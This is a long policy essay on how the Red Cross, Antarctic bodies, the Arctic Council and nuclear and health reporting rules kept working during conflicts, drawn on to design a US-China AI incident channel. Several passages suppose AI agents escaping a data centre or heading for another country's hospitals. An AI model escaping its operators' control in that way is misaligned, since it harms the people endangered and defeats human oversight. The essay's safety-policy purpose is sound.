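Between Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the end of August 2026, the ICRC visited more than 9,800 prisoners from both armies, most of them in Ukraine. Its last visit to prisoners in Russia was in 2024, a spokeswoman confirmed in The Straits Times' *Red Cross says no access to prisoners of war in Russia* (2026). In January 2023, after a trip to Moscow, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, had already said that thousands of prisoners had not received a visit.

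She returned in July 2026 and asked for sustained access, according to ICRC's *Russia* (2026). That month the state news agency RIA Novosti reported that the ICRC had found that conditions for Ukrainian prisoners in Russia met most international standards. A second story said that Russia's human rights commissioner had checked on more than 4,000 of these prisoners in cooperation with the ICRC. Both stories are hard to reconcile with the spokeswoman's statement that delegates had not visited since 2024. A body that rarely publishes its findings is easy to misrepresent.

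Ukraine's human rights commissioner, Dmytro Lubinets, objected to ICRC staff telling prisoners' families that "both sides" should provide access when it was Russia that was refusing it, The Kyiv Independent reported. The refusal can have legal consequences for prisoners. *Russia has kept the Red Cross away from Ukrainian POWs since 2024* (Stanovych, 2026) cites a Ukrainian estimate that about 1,500 captives whom Russia never confirmed as prisoners of war face prosecution.

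Some work continues without visits. The ICRC still collects letters for confirmed prisoners and passes them to the detaining authorities (ICRC, *Ukraine*, 2026). In June 2025, at the request of both governments, its forensic teams helped return the dead from both armies (ICRC, 2025). Russia and Ukraine have also exchanged thousands of prisoners, including 1,000 from each side over three days in May 2025.

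In October 2026 Russia let a papal envoy, Cardinal Matteo Zuppi, see Ukrainian prisoners. The title of Murdoch (2026), *Pope’s envoy becomes first foreign representative to gain access to Ukrainian POWs*, repeats a claim by Lubinets, but the ICRC's own visits up to 2024 contradict it. Zuppi's visit still shows that a government may admit one neutral visitor while refusing another.

### Gaza and Israel

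Hamas never allowed the ICRC to visit the hostages it took to Gaza on 7 October 2023. An ICRC official told Fox News that the organisation was ready to go whenever Hamas gave it the opportunity (*Red Cross official says org has been prepared*). Israel had allowed ICRC visits to Palestinian detainees since 1967 but stopped them in October 2023.

The ICRC could still transfer people between the two sides once they had reached a deal. Arab News' *Red Cross transfers 3 Palestinians held in Israel into Gaza* reports that it had transferred 195 hostages, 35 of them dead, and the bodies of 360 Palestinians since late 2023. ICRC's *Israel and the occupied territories* quotes Spoljaric saying that this role works "provided that the parties come to an agreement".

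Israel kept its ban on Red Cross visits to security prisoners even after the last captives had returned from Gaza, Al-Manar noted. An Israeli prison official had argued that visits could damage prison security and therefore national security, according to The National (2026). Israel's Supreme Court ruled the ban unlawful on 4 June 2026. It found that the ban had no legal basis and broke with decades of practice, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli High Court overturns ban on Red Cross visits to security prisoners*.

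The government was slow to comply. The ICRC (2026) said its team toured part of a military detention facility on 9 September but met no detainees. Later that month the court gave the government until 11 October to explain how visits would resume (Swan, *Give Red Cross access to Palestinian prisoners, Israel’s Supreme Court demands*, 2026). In late October Israel gave the ICRC the first comprehensive list of detainees since the war began, according to The Yeshiva World's *RED CROSS DEVELOPMENT*. Visits had still not resumed on 3 November, Libnanews reported (*Détenus palestiniens : les familles réclament des nouvelles*, 2026).

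### When governments grant access

| Captives | Had the captor accepted the rules? | Did the other side hold captives the captor wanted back? | ICRC visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| British and Americans in Germany, Second World War | Yes | Yes | Regular |
| Soviet soldiers in Germany | Refused to apply them | Yes, but its leaders would not bargain for them | Almost none |
| Russian soldiers in Ukraine | Yes | Yes | Continuing |
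| Ukrainian soldiers in Russia | Yes | Yes | Some until 2024, none since |
| Palestinians in Israel | Had allowed visits since 1967 | Yes, until the last hostages returned | None from October 2023 to early November 2026 |
| Hostages in Gaza | No, since the laws of war forbid taking hostages | Yes | None |

The Red Cross had the best access to prisoners where both sides held some and had accepted the rules before the fighting began, and the worst where one side saw nothing to gain from allowing visits. Russia is hard to fit into this pattern because it has ratified the Geneva Conventions and wants its captured soldiers back, yet still refuses visits.

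One explanation is that Russia has little to gain by changing its policy. Ukraine already admits the ICRC, which would not stop visiting Russian prisoners to punish Moscow. Prisoner exchanges are different because each side gets its own people back on the same day and can withhold the next group if the other cheats. Allowing a visit brings the captor no such immediate benefit and may expose abuse.

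### Money

The ICRC is independent of governments but gets most of its income from them. It first forecast spending of 2.1 billion Swiss francs for 2024, 13% less than in its revised 2023 budget. For 2026 it approved 1.8 billion, 17% less than in 2025, and cut about 2,900 positions because donors were giving less. In September the ICRC warned in its *Renewed Appeal 2026* (2026) that chronic underfunding increasingly threatened its ability to help people. Such cuts can limit its work on both sides of a front even if no donor intends to harm its neutrality.

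### A Red Cross for AI

The ICRC itself is an unlikely home for AI safety cooperation. In a November 2026 statement on AI, its president addressed a different danger, urging states not to hand warfare over to machines (ICRC (2026)).

The closest existing proposal is probably *Incident reporting*, a plan for the United States and China. It recommends voluntary, confidential reports that carry no penalty, because the two countries distrust each other. Developers from both countries would review the reports together. National AI institutions would run the system at first, then hand it to an international institute. The joint review would be hard to continue during a war, when the developers could no longer easily meet. MIT Sloan presents a broader idea, a global AI observatory with a standard database of incidents.

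Confidential reporting has worked well in American aviation. TinyFish, in an article on reporting AI incidents, attributes this to three protections: NASA, not the aviation regulator, holds the reports, NASA removes names, and the people who report get immunity from enforcement. A pilot can rely on that immunity because the government that grants it also controls the penalties. A neutral AI office could promise to keep an American laboratory's report secret, but it could not stop the Chinese military from exploiting the flaw if the report leaked.

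Leaks would be a serious risk. In January 2022 the ICRC discovered that hackers had accessed the personal data of more than 515,000 people, including missing people and detainees. An office that held descriptions of unfixed flaws in advanced AI systems would be a more valuable target, so it should store as little as possible.

The ICRC's methods suggest two jobs for such an office. One would resemble prison visits, where the findings go only to the authorities running the prison. A laboratory could describe an accident to neutral specialists, who would advise it and its own government on how to prevent another. This could make AI safer in both countries without passing technical knowledge between them. But the specialists could be deceived, as Rossel was at Theresienstadt, if the laboratory chose which records to show them.

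The neutral body's other job, passing on AI warnings, would resemble the ICRC's delivery of family messages, which do cross the front. In the Second World War, civilians could send relatives 25 words of personal news on an open form that censors on both sides could read. An AI warning that listed only the network addresses to block could be just as short, and each government could check it before it left the country.

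The two jobs would conflict if the office learned in confidence that an escaped agent was heading for the other side's hospitals. Strict confidentiality would require it to stay silent, as the ICRC's members chose to do in 1942, and people might die who could have been warned. If the office broke its promise, laboratories would stop confiding in it. Its charter would therefore have to state that confidentiality ends when an accident threatens people in another country. This would deter some laboratories from reporting, but they would all know the terms before deciding.

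Reciprocity would be the hardest part to reproduce, because AI safety has no real counterpart to prisoners. Captured soldiers remain in enemy hands, and their families keep demanding news. AI accidents are brief and may be rare, so a government could block the office for years without feeling any loss. Each country would still want warnings about the other's runaway agents, but the side with more advanced laboratories might expect to send more warnings than it received, much as Germany would have returned more wounded men than it got back in 1941.

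Neither side would have to send exactly as many warnings as it received, because a government might also send one to avoid retaliation for an attack it had not ordered. So the office should keep accepting messages from one side after the other stops sending them, just as the ICRC still visits Russian prisoners in Ukraine.

The ICRC's legal arrangements would be easier to copy. The United States and China could recognise the office by treaty before any war, exempt its staff from testifying, and leave the choice of its governors to people outside both governments. They could also fund it several years in advance, so that neither government could close it by missing a payment. A small duty office would need far less money than an organisation that feeds people and runs hospitals in war zones.

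## Why Antarctic cooperation continued in 1982 and the Arctic Council stopped in 2022

A treaty founding a neutral AI office would have to specify what its members should do about their other disputes. Two polar bodies handled that problem differently. In 1982, British and Argentine officials sat in the same Antarctic meetings while their armed forces fought over the Falkland Islands. In 2022, seven states stopped taking part in the Arctic Council because Russia had invaded Ukraine, although none was at war with Russia and the council does not discuss military matters.

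### How the Antarctic Treaty sets claims aside

Britain, Argentina and Chile all claim the Antarctic Peninsula. Howkins (2008) traced their dispute from 1939 to 1959 and described it as a clash between British imperialism and South American nationalism. It nearly turned violent in February 1952, when Argentines at Hope Bay fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party landing supplies.

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959, including the United States, the Soviet Union and those three. It bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests, though soldiers may support scientific work. States with a vote at treaty meetings may inspect each other's stations at any time. The rules apply south of 60° South (FCDO (1961)).

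Article IV leaves the territorial claims unsettled. Under its first paragraph, in the United Nations treaty series, a state that joins the treaty neither gives up its own claim nor accepts anyone else's. Under the second, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Antarctic Treaty*, nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new one.

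Suppose Britain builds a research station on land that Argentina also claims. Without Article IV, Argentina would have to protest or try to remove it, because a long, unopposed occupation can help establish ownership in international law. Under Article IV, the station has no legal effect, so Argentina can leave the scientists alone or even work with them. No one can later cite Argentina's presence at a meeting with British officials as acceptance of the British claim.

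Article IV also gives each claimant a selfish reason to preserve the treaty. On 8 April 1982, six days after Argentina invaded the Falklands, the British foreign secretary, Francis Pym, told Parliament that the article protected Britain's position from erosion by others for as long as the treaty lasted (Hansard, *British Antarctic Territory*). Argentina valued the article too. In July 1978 its foreign minister had asked negotiators to put the same formula into a planned convention on marine life (CCAMLR, 1978), and they did so in 1980.

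### Antarctic meetings during the Falklands War

The marine-life convention entered into force five days after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, and the 1982 Antarctic meetings coincided with some of the worst fighting.

| Date in 1982 | The war | Antarctic cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | The British fleet is sailing south | The marine-life convention enters into force |
| 25 May | Argentine aircraft sink the destroyer *Coventry* and hit the supply ship *Atlantic Conveyor* | The convention's commission opens its first meeting in Hobart, Australia |
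| 28 May | British and Argentine troops fight at Goose Green | Argentina ratifies the convention |
| 8 June | Argentine aircraft bomb British landing ships | The commission's scientific committee is meeting |
| 14 June | The Argentine garrison in the Falklands surrenders | Talks on Antarctic minerals open in Wellington, New Zealand |
| 20 June | The last Argentine post surrenders, about 60 km north of the treaty area | The minerals talks continue |

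British officials worried that the Falklands War would spread south. On 8 April their embassy in Washington asked the United States to seek assurances that Argentina would leave British research stations alone. According to a US State Department memorandum of 14 April, the stations were in danger because they all stood on land that Argentina claimed, and the Argentine military ran seven of Argentina's eight permanent stations. A CIA study had concluded that Argentina was perhaps the country most likely to abandon the Antarctic Treaty if another state threatened its primacy there.

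The memorandum still put the chance of Argentine action in Antarctica at no more than one in ten if fighting began around the Falklands, unless heavy naval losses drove Argentina to strike wherever it could. Argentina did not attack the stations even after a British submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano* on 2 May, killing 323 people.

Article IV was only one of the memorandum's reasons for expecting restraint. Under that article, capturing the stations would not strengthen Argentina's claim. It would also bring no military advantage, draw worldwide condemnation for attacking unarmed scientists, and wreck a system whose members were writing rules on fish and minerals in their own favour. The lack of a military advantage would have been a reason for restraint even without a treaty.

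Events on either side of the 60th parallel suggest that the treaty made some difference. On 3 April Argentine forces captured the British scientific station on South Georgia, north of the line, after a fight with a small party of Royal Marines. In the South Orkney Islands, just south of the line, British and Argentine stations kept working on neighbouring islands throughout the war. The comparison is imperfect, because South Georgia was among the territories Argentina was trying to take. But the treaty helps explain why no marines were stationed in the South Orkneys. When a member of Parliament asked for extra protection for the British Antarctic Territory, a defence minister replied that the treaty prohibited military measures and that Argentina was bound by it too (Hansard (1982)).

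British ministers also kept the two disputes legally separate. On 23 April the government said the Falklands dispute had no legal implications for its Antarctic claim, according to Hansard. It also considered what would happen if that position failed. A week later the prime minister's office received a legal minute, listed as FCO's *Antarctic Treaty*, on how a state of war with Argentina would affect the treaty, though Britain never declared war.

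The clearest evidence of contact between Argentina and Britain is CCAMLR's *Rapport de la premiere reunion de la Commission* (1982), the official record of the marine-life commission's first meeting, in Hobart, which lists both delegations. Ambassador Juan Carlos Beltramino led an Argentine delegation of six, three of whom worked in their foreign ministry's Antarctic and Malvinas Directorate. (Malvinas is the Argentine name for the Falklands.) John Heap, head of the Foreign Office's polar section, led the British delegation. Argentina did not ratify the convention until three days after the meeting opened, but the delegates agreed that every signatory could participate fully in the discussions.

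The war does not appear in the record. Delegates argued about the European Community's membership, the rights of observers and how many members had to be present to take a decision. The Australian minister who opened the meeting came closest to alluding to the war when he praised the treaty members' spirit of cooperation in times that were often difficult.

Scientists from both countries then described their Antarctic research to the scientific committee, and all participants said their countries were willing to submit data. CCAMLR's *Report of the First Meeting of the Scientific Committee* (1982) adds that the secretariat was to write directly to scientists on technical matters, so work between meetings did not have to pass through foreign ministries. Most of this work concerned krill, fish, seals and whales, which had little bearing on the fighting.

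The evidence for Wellington is less direct. American briefing papers in the Reagan Library's *Law of the Sea* (1982) file describe the minerals talks as a meeting of all fourteen states that then had a vote under the treaty, including Britain and Argentina. In July, a minister told Parliament that the talks had produced no agreement on mining, only a procedure for further discussions and a plan to meet again in January (Hansard). There were eleven more formal sessions by 1988, according to the catalogue entry for the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting (1982). Britain and Argentina did not restore diplomatic relations until 1990, so neither had an ambassador in the other's capital during any of those sessions.

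Fear of a UN review gave the treaty's members another reason to stay together. In the same American file, an official named Bob Keating warned on 8 June that the treaty might collapse over minerals, and cited the Falklands as proof that pride and money keep states from accepting each other's claims. He also reported widespread fear that developing countries would demand a UN review if Antarctica's resources looked exploitable. Britain and Argentina both stood to lose influence in such a review.

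### The Arctic Council's pause and partial return

The Arctic Council has eight member states: Canada, Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway, Russia, Sweden and the United States. They founded it in Ottawa in September 1996 by a declaration that, unlike the Antarctic Treaty, is not legally binding. Organisations of Arctic indigenous peoples also have seats, but only the states make decisions, and they do so by consensus. The chair passes every two years to a different state, which normally hosts the main meetings. Working groups of specialists do most of the work, on subjects such as pollution, wildlife and oil spills. A footnote to the declaration says that the council "should not deal with matters related to military security".

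That division seemed to work after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Maritime Magazine noted that Western states excluded Russia from Arctic security forums, including a regular meeting of military officers. The council continued its work under Canada's chairmanship, and in 2017 all eight members signed an agreement to make scientific fieldwork across their borders easier.

Russia held the Arctic Council's chair when it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. A week later, the other seven member states condemned the invasion in the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Joint Statement on Arctic Council Cooperation following Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (2022), but reaffirmed the council's "enduring value". They refused to travel to Russia for council meetings and paused their participation in all others, including those of the working groups (The Barents Observer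 (2022)).

On 9 March Heidi Kutz, a Canadian official responsible for Arctic affairs, told a parliamentary committee that the pause would last until members had worked out how the council could function with Russia as chair (openparliament.ca, 2022). Her evidence suggests that Russia's chairmanship was a large part of the problem. It was probably not the only reason for the pause, because the other seven members had justified it by Russia's violation of Ukraine's sovereignty, and they would have wanted to protest even if another country had been chair.

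Russia called the decision regrettable and argued that Arctic cooperation should be kept separate from tensions elsewhere, according to the legal scholar Timo Koivurova. Russia had started the war, which surely did not make the other members more willing to accept this argument. On 14 March Russia said it would continue to discuss Arctic issues at its own chairmanship events (Kobe University, 2022). Sherri Goodman, a former US defence official, judged that cooperation among the eight was "over for now" (ArcticToday's *Arctic Council nations are 'pausing' work after Russia's invasion of Ukraine*).

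The council came back in stages.

- In June 2022 the seven announced a limited resumption, in the Finnish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Joint statement on the limited resumption of Arctic Council cooperation*. They restarted only projects without Russian participation. These came from a work plan that all eight had approved in 2021, so nobody needed a new decision from Russia.
- In May 2023 Russia handed the chair to Norway at an online meeting, and all eight agreed on a short statement.
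- In August 2023 the members agreed on a way for working groups to take decisions in writing.
- In February 2024 they allowed the working groups to meet online with Russian specialists, almost two years after the pause began. Russia suspended its annual payments to the council that same month.

Denmark took over the chair in May 2025, in another online handover, and is due to hold it until 2027. It gave Greenland, its self-governing territory, a leading role, and Greenland's foreign minister became the council's chair. In January 2026 Trump, who wanted the United States to own Greenland, threatened tariffs on eight European countries that opposed him. Four of them, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, were council members. He dropped the threat four days later.

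The Arctic Council was not among the 66 organisations the United States announced it was leaving that month. But the dispute exposed a weakness that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had not, because now one member, the United States, wanted the territory of another, Denmark. The council has no equivalent of Article IV to let Americans and Danes keep working together without affecting either side's position. Both countries had joined a 2022 statement that made territorial integrity a core principle of the council's work.

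### Which differences mattered

Antarctic Treaty meetings since 2022 help to separate the possible explanations, because they have taken place during the same war that stopped the Arctic Council. Russia and Ukraine both have a vote at these meetings, and all seven states that paused their work in the Arctic Council also belong to the treaty.

| Factor | Antarctic bodies, 1982 | Arctic Council, 2022 | Antarctic bodies since 2022 |
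|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Treaties | Declaration | Treaties |
| Who was fighting | Two members | One member against an outsider | Two members |
| Host or chair | Australia and New Zealand hosted | Russia held the chair | Other states hosted; Ukraine has chaired the marine-life commission |
| Scale of the war | About 900 deaths in ten weeks | Europe's largest war since 1945 | The same war |
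| Domestic pressure to cut contact | Strong, but few people noticed the meetings | Strong, and aimed at many institutions | The same, but less attention |
| What a state lost by leaving | A say over fish and minerals, and perhaps protection for its claim | Mainly research and shared projects | A say over fishing and protected areas |
| Outcome | Continued | Stopped, then partly resumed | Continued, with less agreement |

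In May 2022, three months into Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Germany hosted the Antarctic Treaty's annual meeting in Berlin with Russian and Ukrainian delegates present. Governments that would not send diplomats to Arkhangelsk sent them to the meeting in Berlin. The scale of the war and pressure at home therefore do not fully explain the Arctic pause. This makes it more likely that Russia's chairmanship of the Arctic Council mattered, and that a body meeting outside Russia could have kept more of its members talking.

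Luck also played a part in 1982. The treaty's previous regular meeting was in Buenos Aires in June and July 1981. If Argentina had hosted it a year later, British officials would have had to choose between missing the meeting and travelling to an enemy capital.

The marine-life commission adopted a rule that reduces this danger. After Australia's term, the chair would pass among members in English alphabetical order, while the commission's headquarters stayed in Hobart. In 2023 that order made a Ukrainian, Vitalii Tsymbaliuk, the chair. Russian delegates still attended, without having to travel to Ukraine.

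The legal basis probably mattered less than it seems. A treaty could not have forced the other seven Arctic Council members to attend a meeting in Russia. But the Antarctic agreements give members a reason to attend, because the marine-life commission decides by consensus and an absent state cannot block a decision it dislikes. The Arctic Council mostly produces assessments and recommendations, so a government can stay away for a year without much immediate harm.

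That difference also shows up within the Arctic. Norway and Russia still set joint catch limits for Barents Sea cod each year, although Koivurova wrote that the invasion quickly ended all Arctic international cooperation. Both countries need the limits because either could ruin the other's fishery by overfishing. Norway kept the arrangement even though it condemned the war as firmly as the rest of the seven.

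Losing the council's scientific contacts did harm, but more slowly, and ministers would not have faced angry voters over it in March 2022. In 2024 Efrén López-Blanco and colleagues compared a network of Arctic research stations with and without those in Russia. They found that leaving out the Russian stations distorted the picture of Arctic conditions, in some respects by as much as climate change is expected to alter them by 2100.

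The Antarctic bodies have survived the war in Ukraine but are working poorly. Their members have not agreed to give Canada or Belarus a vote at treaty meetings, and in 2024 the marine-life commission could not agree to renew the rule that spread the krill catch around the Antarctic Peninsula. The war is not the only cause, since Russia and China had already blocked new marine reserves for years before the invasion. In 2025 Russian authorities in occupied Crimea detained Leonid Pshenichnov, a Ukrainian biologist who had long worked with the commission, and accused him of treason for helping Ukraine's efforts to restrict krill fishing. The commission's rules kept Russia and Ukraine participating but could not protect a scientist under Russian control.

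### Did leaving out security protect the Arctic Council?

The footnote that keeps military security off the Arctic Council's agenda probably helped the council survive after 2014. Delegates could discuss oil spills without having to argue about Crimea, and governments that wanted to punish Russia could exclude it from a separate military forum. But the footnote may deserve only part of the credit many people gave it, because the rupture was milder in 2014 than in 2022 and Canada, not Russia, held the chair.

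The Arctic Council's rule against discussing military matters offered little protection in 2022. Such a rule can prevent quarrels at meetings, but it can't make states attend. The other seven members stayed away because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and did not accuse Russia of bringing military matters into the council.

The Antarctic Treaty addresses security by banning military activity in a defined area and letting members check that the others comply. In April 1982 Pym could therefore tell Parliament that inspections supported the view that Argentina was observing the treaty. This gave British ministers a factual answer to anyone who feared that Antarctic cooperation was helping the enemy. In 2022, ministers from Arctic states had no similar finding to cite, because the Arctic Council had never examined what Russia's forces were doing in the Arctic.

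The non-military mandate of the UN's AI panel and dialogue may keep their meetings calmer, but it will not stop a government from boycotting them over Taiwan. A US-China channel could instead include a narrow military promise that both sides can check, such as not using the duty offices and their communication lines for any other military purpose. This would cover far less than Antarctic demilitarisation, but each side would still have to allow the other some inspection.

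### Rules an AI agreement could borrow

An AI version of Article IV could state that nothing in the agreement or done under it counts as accepting or weakening either side's position on export controls, sanctions or the status of Taiwan. A Chinese official could then answer an American warning without appearing to accept the chip controls. If an AI agent escaped from a data centre in Taipei, engineers there could send Beijing a list of network addresses without either side conceding anything about who governs the island.

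The second half of Article IV would be much harder to copy. Antarctic claimants agreed to stop making new claims, which they could accept because little on the continent was about to change. A freeze on new chip controls would be a much bigger concession for Washington, which has tightened its controls several times since October 2022. The treaty also covers land with no permanent population. British officials considered extending it to the Falklands and decided it did not suit islands whose inhabitants had their own wishes. Taiwan has about 23 million people, so a clause could set its status aside for sending warnings but would not settle the dispute.

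The chair is easier to fix. If the United States and China took turns chairing and hosting an AI body, whichever was not hosting could refuse to travel to the other's capital. The body could instead have its headquarters and hold all its meetings in a third country, as the marine-life commission does in Hobart. The chair could have no power over invitations or the calendar, and the role could pass automatically to the head of the secretariat if either government objected.

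Working groups also need rules for resuming work that are agreed before any suspension. The Arctic Council had a work plan approved by all eight members, which let the seven members other than Russia resume some projects within about three months. But it had no agreed way for specialists to keep working with Russian colleagues while ministers stayed away, and it took until 2024 to arrange even online meetings. An AI agreement could let technical groups keep working in writing and online when political meetings are suspended, unless a government specifically withdraws its own experts. The secretariat could write directly to the experts in these groups, as the Antarctic marine-life secretariat did from 1982.

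The Arctic states could also do useful work without Russia, because a study of polar bears in Canada is worth having by itself. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing would need both governments, because if either withdrew its duty officers, the other would have nobody to warn. The restart rule would therefore have to bring both back. It could, for example, require both offices to exchange a test message a fixed time after any suspension, say 14 days. Neither government would then have to ask its rival for a new meeting while it was still protesting.

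## Do states report emergencies when reporting is costly?

Test messages keep a warning line working, but a government may still choose not to report a real accident. Two agreements already oblige states to warn others about emergencies that could cross borders, one covering nuclear accidents and the other disease. States have complied unevenly, and their record is the best available guide to how the United States and China might use an AI incident channel.

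### The nuclear convention

Governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster. The United States and China are both parties. A party must give notice when an accident involves a listed facility or activity, such as a reactor or a shipment of nuclear waste, and radioactive material has escaped or is likely to. The duty applies only if the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The country that had the accident decides whether it meets these conditions.

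That country must then "forthwith" tell the states that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), what happened, when and where. It must promptly follow up with whatever it knows about the cause, the size and make-up of the release, the weather and any protective measures. Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender gave it in confidence. Every party must keep a contact point available at all times. The convention sets no deadline in hours and no penalty for failing to report, and a state can opt out of arbitration and World Court jurisdiction when it joins.

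The duty to report covers only some military accidents. It applies to accidents involving "any nuclear reactor wherever located", including a submarine's, but not to those involving nuclear weapons. States "may" report other accidents, and the five recognised nuclear powers have said they would report those involving nuclear weapons.

### The health regulations

According to the Transparency Policy Project, the World Health Organization (WHO) has had reporting rules since 1951, but by the 1970s they covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever, and governments routinely neglected them. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, states agreed on a much broader version, WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)*.

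A government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency. It should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so a notice can be on time even if it arrives three days after the national government first hears of the outbreak. A single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza always requires notice. For any other event, officials consider whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade. They must notify WHO if the answer to at least two of these questions is yes. The risk that other countries will punish an outbreak with travel or trade restrictions therefore counts as a reason to report it.

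WHO can learn of an outbreak from news stories, doctors or other states without waiting for the government concerned to report it. It can then ask that government, which has 24 hours to reply. States should also report within 24 hours when they find evidence of a danger elsewhere, such as an infected traveller arriving from abroad.

Amendments to the International Health Regulations adopted in 2024 say that WHO "should" share what it knows with other states if a government rejects its offer to collaborate and the danger is great enough. The earlier wording was "may". The amendments also created a higher level of alert, the pandemic emergency. They have been in force since 19 September 2025 and apply to 182 of the 196 parties, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations* page.

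The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025. In a joint statement published by the US health department (HHS), Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the amendments threatened American sovereignty and did too little about WHO's susceptibility to political influence, most notably from China. Kennedy also claimed that WHO could now order lockdowns. Experts consulted for *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025) called that untrue, and the regulations define WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice. New Vision reported that the earlier version still applies to states that rejected the changes.

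### Seven emergencies

| Emergency | Began | First official notice or admission | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | 26 April 1986 | Soviet statement, 28 April | Almost 3 days |
| SARS | First known case, 16 November 2002 | China confirmed an outbreak to WHO, about 11 February 2003 | About 12 weeks |
| Fukushima | 11 March 2011 | Japan told the IAEA, 11 March | Hours |
| Ruthenium cloud | Probably 25-26 September 2017 | None | No state has accepted responsibility |
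| Nyonoksa explosion | 8 August 2019 | Russia admitted that a radioactive source was involved, 10 August | 2 days, and only in part |
| COVID-19 | Earliest confirmed illness, about 8 December 2019 | China answered WHO's questions, 3 January 2020 | Nearly 4 weeks |
| Omicron variant | First known sample, 9 November 2021 | South Africa told WHO, 24 November | 15 days, but about 5 after a laboratory first noticed it |

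The Soviet government admitted the Chernobyl accident only after others had detected it. On the morning of 28 April 1986, a monitor at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radioactive particles on a worker's shoes. Soviet officials first told Swedish diplomats they knew of no accident, but that evening Soviet television broadcast a short statement acknowledging one. The government had also been slow to learn how serious the accident was, because the plant's director had sent his superiors a radiation reading far below the real level.

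Japan could hardly have hidden the Fukushima accident, since it followed a tsunami that people watched live on television, but it was slower to admit how bad the accident was. The operator, TEPCO, did not acknowledge until May 2011 that reactor fuel had melted down, and a 2016 inquiry found that its president had told staff not to use the word "meltdown".

In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up radioactive ruthenium-106 that no country had reported releasing. Olivier Masson and colleagues later traced it to the southern Urals, home to Russia's large Mayak nuclear complex. Russia denied that Mayak was the source. The amounts over Europe were too small to hurt anyone, so even a state that admitted the release could have argued that it had no duty to report it. Outside monitoring showed that there had been an accident, but it did not get Russia to admit to one.

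The Nyonoksa explosion happened during work on a weapon at a Russian naval test site on the White Sea. The defence ministry said radiation was normal, but the nearby city of Severodvinsk announced a brief rise and then deleted the announcement. Two days after the explosion, Russia's nuclear corporation, Rosatom, acknowledged that its employees killed in the explosion had been working with a radioactive power source. American officials later said the explosion involved a nuclear-powered missile. Around the time of the explosion, several Russian stations in the network that monitors the nuclear test ban stopped transmitting data.

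WHO picked up signs of SARS within weeks but could not publish them. According to *Empowered by Information* (Ge 2025), a system that searches online news alerted WHO on 27 November 2002 to a possible influenza outbreak in southern China, but the Chinese government dismissed WHO's request for details. China confirmed an outbreak only after a second request the following February, and said it was under control. WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. In April, Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, revealed that Beijing's hospitals had far more cases than the government had admitted.

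China was faster with COVID-19, though WHO again learned of the outbreak before China reported it. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission. WHO asked for verification on 1 January, and China answered on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. Police had by then reprimanded a Wuhan doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues. On 11 January, a scientist in Shanghai released the virus's genome without official permission, more than a week after Chinese laboratories had sequenced it. China confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. A week later, Wuhan's mayor said on state television that he had needed authorisation from above to disclose information.

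South Africa reported Omicron quickly and suffered for it. Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries the day after WHO received the report, and the United States and many others followed. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its skill in sequencing. The Netherlands later found the variant in samples taken there before South Africa's announcement.

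These emergencies all came to light. Nobody can count the accidents that governments hid successfully, so the list probably makes concealment look less effective than it is.

### What larger studies found

The political scientist Catherine Worsnop argued in *Provoking Barriers* (2017) that states conceal outbreaks partly because other states cannot credibly promise to avoid excessive restrictions once they learn of an outbreak. She later tested that idea with a dataset on how quickly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. She found evidence that delays came from unwillingness to report as well as from poor laboratories and too few doctors, so paying for better surveillance may not be enough to prevent them.

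States have reason to fear restrictions when they report an outbreak. Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism after it reported cholera in 1991, according to Malani and Laxminarayan (2007). Worsnop and colleagues (2022), in *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision*, showed that the number of states restricting their borders rose when WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency and then a pandemic. The virus was also spreading at the time, so it is hard to say how many would have imposed restrictions without the declarations.

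The clearest evidence that governments respond to rewards and penalties comes from meningitis reporting. An outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca led Saudi Arabia to require pilgrims to be vaccinated, and its officials reportedly gave particular attention to travellers from countries known to have the disease. From 1996, a new international group supplied subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an epidemic. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) compared reports from 54 African countries before and after each change. Under the Saudi rule, the share of countries reporting any meningitis fell by about 5 percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend. After the vaccine programme began, it rose by about 6 points a year. Measles reporting, which neither policy affected, showed no similar changes.

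The fall was sharpest outside the "meningitis belt", the countries with a long history of epidemics. Nobody would have believed a government inside the belt that suddenly reported no cases, but one outside could stop reporting without raising suspicion. Laxminarayan and colleagues caution that this kind of study cannot prove cause. WHO also standardised its reporting method in the 1990s, though that should have helped most inside the belt, where reporting changed less.

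Ge studied whether WHO's power to publish without consent made states more open. In Ge's model, foreign governments respond to a known outbreak with aid and with bans on travellers and goods. They send more aid to a country they have close ties with, and are less willing to impose a ban because it would hurt them too. If *a* is the strength of those ties, from 0 to 1, and aid costs twice as much as a ban, a severe outbreak brings aid of (1 + *a*)/2 and a ban of 1 − *a*. The country loses 1 from an outbreak that nobody abroad knows about, and aid reduces that loss while a ban adds to it.

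| Country | Aid | Ban | Total loss if others know | Loss if the secret holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
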